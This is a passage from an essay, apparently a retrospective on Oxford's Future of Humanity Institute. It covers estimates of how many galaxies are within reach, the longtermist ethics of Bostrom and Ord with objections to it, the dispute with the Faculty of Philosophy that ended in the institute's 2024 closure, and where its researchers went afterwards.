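They wanted to make the Fermi paradox harder. If humans could do this, so could aliens, and probes launched five billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from some 77 million galaxies. Sandberg helped to strengthen the paradox in 2013 and then to dissolve it in 2018, but the two papers are compatible. The easier intergalactic travel is, the stronger the evidence that nobody is out there, and the later paper makes that conclusion easier to accept. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes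 a simpler model by the astronomer David Kipping, who prefers not to assume any particular mechanism because guesses about "advanced" behaviour tend to become dated. His model uses the rate at which spreading civilisations appear, their speed, and the date when they start.

For the human case, the best check on Andersen's figure is *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), by another FHI researcher. The paper calculates the size of the "affectable universe", the region that a signal sent from Earth today at the speed of light could ever reach. Nothing can travel faster than light, so humans could never settle beyond this region.

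| Source | Speed | Galaxies within reach | Share of the author's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Omens* | not given | 100 billion | a third |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 0.07% |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | 80% of light speed | 762 million | 0.4% |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | 99% of light speed | 4.13 billion | 2.4% |
| Ord | light speed | about 20 billion | about 5% |

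Armstrong and Sandberg count about 170 billion bright galaxies in the observable universe, while Ord estimates 400 billion of all kinds. The figure in the essay is much too high on either count. The affectable universe has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, roughly a third of the observable universe's 46.4 billion, but volume grows with the cube of the radius, so its volume is only about 4.5 per cent as large. Sandberg in conversation, or Andersen in his notes, may have assumed that a third of the radius meant a third of the galaxies.

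### Lives that nobody has lived yet

The mistake hardly affects the moral argument, which would work with a single galaxy. Bostrom published it in 2003, two years before he founded FHI, in a paper called "Astronomical Waste". Its main premises are these:

1. Humanity could settle a vast region of space and support an enormous number of good lives there.
2. An outcome is better the more well-being it contains in total, and a life counts equally whenever someone lives it.
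3. If good lives never begin, that is therefore a loss, even though nobody exists to suffer it.
4. Delay forfeits a small part of this future, while an existential catastrophe forfeits nearly all of it.
5. People alive now can change the risk of such a catastrophe.

The fourth premise reverses the case for rushing into space that the first three seem to make, and Ord's later figures show how little would be lost by waiting. Each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or about one part in five billion of the affectable universe. A year's delay would be worth it if it improved humanity's chance of ever setting out by the same proportion. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02 per cent of the affectable universe out of reach.

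Newberry reports in *How many lives does the future hold* that Bostrom estimated in 2014 that the future could contain at least 10<sup>35</sup> human lives, or 10<sup>58</sup> if digital people count. Using the smaller figure, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion billion would be worth 10<sup>17</sup> lives on average, more than ten million times the present population of the Earth. In his Atlantic interview with Andersen, which appears in condensed form as Bostrom (2012) in *Human Extinction*, Bostrom said that reducing existential risk beats almost anything else *if* future generations matter in proportion to their numbers.

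Toby Ord had founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity, and he and his wife hoped to give away £1 million over their careers. When Andersen met him that December, Ord was "not sure if existential risk is a bigger issue than global poverty" and was splitting his efforts between the two while he decided. But he found it increasingly plausible that existential risk was the biggest moral issue in the world.

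Ord's work on poverty had already taught him to think in these terms. He had shown that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by several orders of magnitude, so a donor who chooses carelessly can lose 99 per cent of the good the money might have done. This was an early contribution to effective altruism, a movement to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, which Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill helped to start in Oxford. If a mosquito net can be a hundred times better than another purchase, it is natural to ask whether something else is a hundred times better than the net. Effective altruists took up existential risk partly from FHI, and FHI began to choose research topics by asking where its work would make the most difference. This closeness later hurt the institute when the movement got into trouble.

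By 2020 Ord had decided that protecting humanity's long-term future should be a central priority of our time, and he argued for this in his book *The Precipice*. Philosophers now call this general outlook longtermism. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, with AI the largest single source, and presented the figure as a judgment rather than a measurement. Besides total well-being, he appealed to what a catastrophe would do to people alive today and to what we owe past generations who handed down an unfinished project.

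One strong objection is to the third premise. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that morality is about making existing people happy, not creating more happy people. A couple who decide against having a child have not wronged that child, because the child never exists. On this view, the 10<sup>35</sup> lives do not count. Extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but the galaxies left empty afterwards would be no further loss to anyone.

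The best reply comes from the Oxford philosopher John Broome in his book *Weighing Lives* (2004). He compares three worlds that differ only for one child. In the first, the child is never born. In the second, the child has a good life, and in the third, a better one. If adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, the first world is exactly as good as the second and exactly as good as the third, so the second and third must be equally good. But the third is better than the second, because it is better for the child and worse for nobody.

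Narveson's defenders can answer that the world without the child is hard to compare with the other two, rather than equally good. Broome objects that if adding people makes worlds incomparable, then adding enough of them could stop us from calling a change worse even when it also harms people who already exist. His reply seriously weakens the simplest form of the objection. But it doesn't show that 10<sup>35</sup> possible lives should count in full, since someone could give them some weight without letting them outweigh everything else.

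Much of Ord's practical case holds without them. If the risk of extinction this century is anywhere near one in six, the eight billion people already alive have strong reason to want it reduced. But on that basis, work to reduce the risk has to compete with malaria nets on cost-effectiveness. Researchers can measure in trials how many deaths a net prevents, but nobody has a comparable figure for a year of research on existential risk.

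## The dispute with the Faculty of Philosophy and the closure

*The Precipice* came out in March 2020. Later that year the Faculty of Philosophy barred FHI from hiring and fundraising, and less than four years later the university closed the institute.

Several FHI staff told Ough that relations with the Faculty worsened after Chris Timpson became its chair in 2018. Timpson chose not to comment, so only the staff's side is public. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, the book that contains his chapter on FHI, Ough (2025) reports that in 2019 the staff listed existential risks to the institute itself in a shared document and voted on them. Many people suggested trouble with the university's administration, including a hiring freeze, so FHI's detractors were unfair when they later joked that an institute devoted to the future had failed to foresee its own end. Another popular entry was the risk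 that too much of FHI's work would stay in private documents and have no wider effect. The list itself apparently stayed private and had no wider effect.

FHI still had much of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant, so the ban on fundraising probably hurt less than the ban on hiring. The hiring ban did so much damage partly because FHI relied on short contracts. Sandberg explains in the Final Report that firing anyone at the university was practically impossible, so FHI hired people for two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30 per cent. This let Bostrom take a chance on unusual candidates, but it also meant that the institute had to keep recruiting to stay the same size. If an institute with 40 people on first contracts replaced nobody and renewed at that rate, it would have about 12 people three years later. The Faculty allowed some exceptions after negotiation, but by June 2022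 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 headcount.

The clearest loss to anyone outside FHI came during the pandemic. Jan Kulveit had led a project there that forecast the first wave of Covid-19, and he wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered him money, but the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because he meant to spend it on outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

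FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. In 2021 the governance team left, and FHI moved to Trajan House, an office on the edge of Oxford that it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar organisations. The building had a nap room, but university regulations prevented FHI's staff from using it.

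In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in a letter to Bostrom, which he also shared with FHI's staff and some of its allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had hurt the institute. The letter eventually reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom considered it well-meaning but told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

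Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left in June 2022. The Faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. Sometime that year, the staff also lost the ability to update their own website.

For one summer, Sam Bankman-Fried seemed to offer a way out of the dispute. He was a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist who planned to give large sums to longtermist causes, and people from Trajan House travelled to and from his base in the Bahamas. Ord was apparently one of the few who were reluctant to get involved. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022 (Ough puts it in October). He had defrauded its customers, and the scandal damaged the reputation of effective altruism and of institutions close to it, including FHI.

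### The email and the investigation

Two months later Bostrom learned that somebody was searching the archives of the Extropians, an email list where he had discussed future technology in the 1990s. Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic of the movement, had found a message Bostrom sent in 1996. Bostrom published it himself, with an apology dated 9 January 2023, and Sandberg shared the document on Twitter.

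Bostrom had written the email at 23, during a discussion of offensive ways of communicating. As an example of the blunt statements he liked, he wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people and said he thought this was true. He added that he did not dislike Black people, but that most listeners would hear the sentence as hatred, and he used a racial slur to spell out what they would hear.

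In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the message disgusting and the slur repulsive. He said he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it in 1996, and he apologised again. He also wrote that it did not represent his views "then or now", which is hard to reconcile with his statement in the email that he believed the claim. He said unequal access to education, nutrition and health care causes some differences in cognitive capacity, and left it to people with more knowledge to debate whether genes played any part. He denied supporting eugenics as most people understand the word, though he favoured wide parental choice over genetic screening and some forms of enhancement.

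One FHI alumnus told Ough the apology was "insensitive", and Torres and other critics took the two documents as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. The university suspended Bostrom while it and the Faculty investigated. According to a note Bostrom later added to his apology, the investigators told him on 10 August 2023 that they did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He returned to work.

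During the suspension he could not contact his colleagues or do anything connected with FHI. The remaining staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but Ough heard that the university refused to discuss it with them because that was a matter for the director. So for months FHI had nobody who could negotiate for it.

The senior staff looked for ways to save the institute over these years. They considered hiring a chief executive to run it while Bostrom directed its research. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, or leaving the university. They were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford, and they suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move to Physics. Ough reports this suspicion but offers no further evidence for it.

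In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to his desk and asked for his computer back. The institute closed on 16 April. Bostrom was working on a book in an Alpine chalet at the time. He told Ough that the news was a relief, because he had expected the Faculty to let FHI "bleed out". Ord organised a wake at an Oxford pub, where he called the closure "overdetermined".

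### Why did it close?

Oxford has never explained the decision in detail. It told Ough in a statement that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It also recognised the institute's important contribution to an emerging field. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage FHI. He says he asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision and was told it had not, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

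The point about bandwidth is not very convincing. FHI was by then a small remnant of what it had been, and Ough reports that within four months of closing it Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI. Oxford might have meant that FHI took more effort to manage than other groups of its size, but that would still leave unexplained why it took so much effort.

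FHI's former staff mostly blame obstruction. All those Ough interviewed believed the Faculty's restrictions were designed to stifle their work. Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and in an online discussion of his report, Carrick Flynn, a former administrator, wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it." FHI's closing statement, which Ord posted, refers to "administrative headwinds". Bostrom told Ough about a culture in which a philosopher who taught ancient philosophy would retire after 40 years and the Faculty would appoint another to do the same.

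The restrictions clearly existed and crippled the institute, but the motive for them is not known. Nobody from the Faculty has publicly explained the freeze. The Faculty might have resented FHI, or it might no longer have been able to cope with the way FHI behaved. FHI's staff saw the delays and refusals but could only guess at the reasons.

Some of them thought FHI had brought much of this on itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped run the institute for four years from 2011, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In the same discussion of Sandberg's report, he predicted that "garden variety incompetence" by Bostrom in managing the relationship would prove to be the biggest cause of the outcome. The known lapses sound trivial. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments, and FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and failed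 to cancel it, leaving the Faculty to pay the monthly charges. But an administrator who deals with many such lapses may stop doing favours.

Ó hÉigeartaigh had some evidence that a different approach worked. When he arrived, FHI's staff regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. He began meeting the administrator monthly to discuss FHI's plans, and found that the institute could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed the right process or told the right person. The administrator was soon working overtime to help FHI meet its deadlines. This was years before the freeze, and Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts it would have worked so well later, once both sides were entrenched.

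Bostrom seems to have spent little time on such things. Singh, who was at times his executive assistant, told Ough that he disliked interruptions so much that she knocked on his office door only seven or eight times in five years. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who also thinks much of FHI's research was poor, said his stubbornness suited a philosopher better than the head of an institute in a political setting. Sandberg concedes, under the heading "Where we failed", that FHI did not invest enough in university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages.

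These admissions deserve more weight than the complaints about bureaucracy, because they come from people who admired FHI and had little to gain by criticising it. Cotton-Barratt still thinks Bostrom did "a great job building FHI". The admissions make it much harder to argue that FHI was blameless and the Faculty merely jealous, though they do not show that a total freeze was a reasonable response.

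Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, offers an explanation that does not assume anyone behaved badly. He told Ough that the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". A report that changed how governments thought about pandemics might matter a great deal to FHI and very little to the Faculty. As FHI's funding grew and came with fewer conditions, the institute had less reason to produce work the Faculty would value.

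The mismatch worsened as FHI grew. Ough writes that it became larger than the faculty that housed it. That is doubtful as a headcount, since Oxford has one of the largest philosophy departments in the world, but FHI did attract more money and attention. Most of its staff were not philosophers, so a department used to appointing lecturers who would stay for decades had to process many short contracts for biologists, computer scientists and lawyers.

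The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is the best available test of these explanations. It began in 2018, belonged to the same Faculty, and later shared Trajan House with FHI. It worked on closely related subjects, including longtermism, existential risk and AI, and could still recruit while FHI could not. The Faculty was evidently willing to house this kind of research, which counts against the idea that it objected to the subject itself. But GPI's philosophers published in journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, and Ough describes GPI as "less zany" than FHI and more academically legible. That difference supports Bowerman's explanation, though GPI's ability to recruit would also be consistent with FHI's management being the problem.

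In 2024 and again in 2025, Ough cited GPI as an institute that had survived the Faculty's bureaucracy. GPI closed at the end of July 2025, a little over 15 months after FHI. It gave no reason on its closing page, so the closure could have been due to the Faculty, the funders or the choices of its own staff. The closure weakens the hopeful lesson that FHI would have survived if it had behaved more like GPI. The comparison still helps to explain the freeze, because it concerns how the Faculty treated the two groups while both were running.

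Outsiders attributed the closure to scandal. The Guardian's headline described FHI as an institute run by an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher", based on a single donation from Musk, and its article recounted effective altruism's scandals. Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, ran the headline *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*. Critics such as Torres saw the email as part of a wider case against longtermism.

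Scandal cannot have been the original cause, because the freeze began about two years before FTX fell and before the email came to light. Losing FTX money cannot have hurt FHI much either, because the freeze already restricted its fundraising. Either scandal might still have influenced the Faculty's decision in late 2023 about whether a shrunken and troublesome institute was worth keeping. The university had just cleared Bostrom and denied any connection, but it would have had reason to deny one whether or not one existed. The suspension did more demonstrable harm than the bad publicity, because it left FHI without a negotiator in the last year when a rescue might have been possible.

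Most likely, FHI neglected a relationship that was always going to be difficult, and the Faculty responded with restrictions severe enough to close the institute. It is impossible to judge how much of that severity was deliberate until someone on the Faculty's side describes what happened.

### 308 emails

By the end, many of FHI's staff would have agreed with Andersen that Oxford was "a strange choice" of home. Flynn once had to read and write 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had already approved it. Staff jokingly adopted the "Oxford" as a unit of measurement equal to 308 emails.

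Bostrom had offered an answer to Andersen's puzzle in a 2018 poem, "FHI at Oxford". He describes the university as a "big creaky wheel" that takes "a thousand years to turn", and complains of its thousand meetings, emails and rules. Yet he finds hiding places in this "magisterial inefficiency" where "fragile weeds" such as FHI can bloom. He adds that FHI's odd habits attract little ridicule in a place where people still wear gowns.

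The poem describes a real advantage. An organisation that changes slowly is also slow to get rid of things, so a small group with outside money could spend years on questions that most academics thought silly, and Oxford's name helped to make those questions respectable. But the rules that made Oxford so stable also applied to every appointment and grant. FHI rarely had to ask for anything when it had three researchers, but with 40 on short contracts it had to ask all the time, and it needed the goodwill of the people whose procedures it had been avoiding.

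*FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* reproduces a personal note in which Sandberg used a similar image. He compared Oxford to a coral reef full of nooks where colourful fish could hide, and said that FHI "grew too big for its hole".

The institute could have left Oxford while it was strong, as its governance team did. Bostrom told Ough he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. It is less clear that he should have started elsewhere, since his first funding came through Oxford. A think tank in Silicon Valley could have hired faster, but it would have had to earn the credibility that FHI got from Oxford. After the closure, someone proposed an "FHI of the West" in Berkeley, California.

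### The people Andersen quoted

Of the six people in "Omens", only Bostrom, Ord and Sandberg were still at FHI when it closed. Their most recent known positions date from 2024 and 2025, so some may have changed by 2026.

Daniel Dewey was still at FHI in October 2014, when he made a bingo game out of the institute's favourite phrases and activities. He then worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, starting before it became FHI's main funder. Robin Hanson was only ever an associate, and remained an economist at George Mason University in Virginia throughout FHI's existence. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to develop safe AI, and became its chief mathematician.

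Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm, where Ough expected him to have much the same freedom he had at FHI. He was also finishing *Grand Futures*, an enormous book about the physical limits of what civilisations can achieve. Ord worked on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School after the closure. By 2025 he was at Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Forethought is based in Oxford but is not affiliated with the university. William MacAskill also works there.

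Bostrom became principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a company registered in August 2023, the month Oxford cleared him. His book *Deep Utopia*, about a world in which superintelligence has gone well, came out in 2024. He told Ough that it might be his last, because books take years and he thinks shorter projects are better suited to the time left before AI transforms the world. He was in no hurry to return to a university, saying, "I feel I've had my fill of academia."
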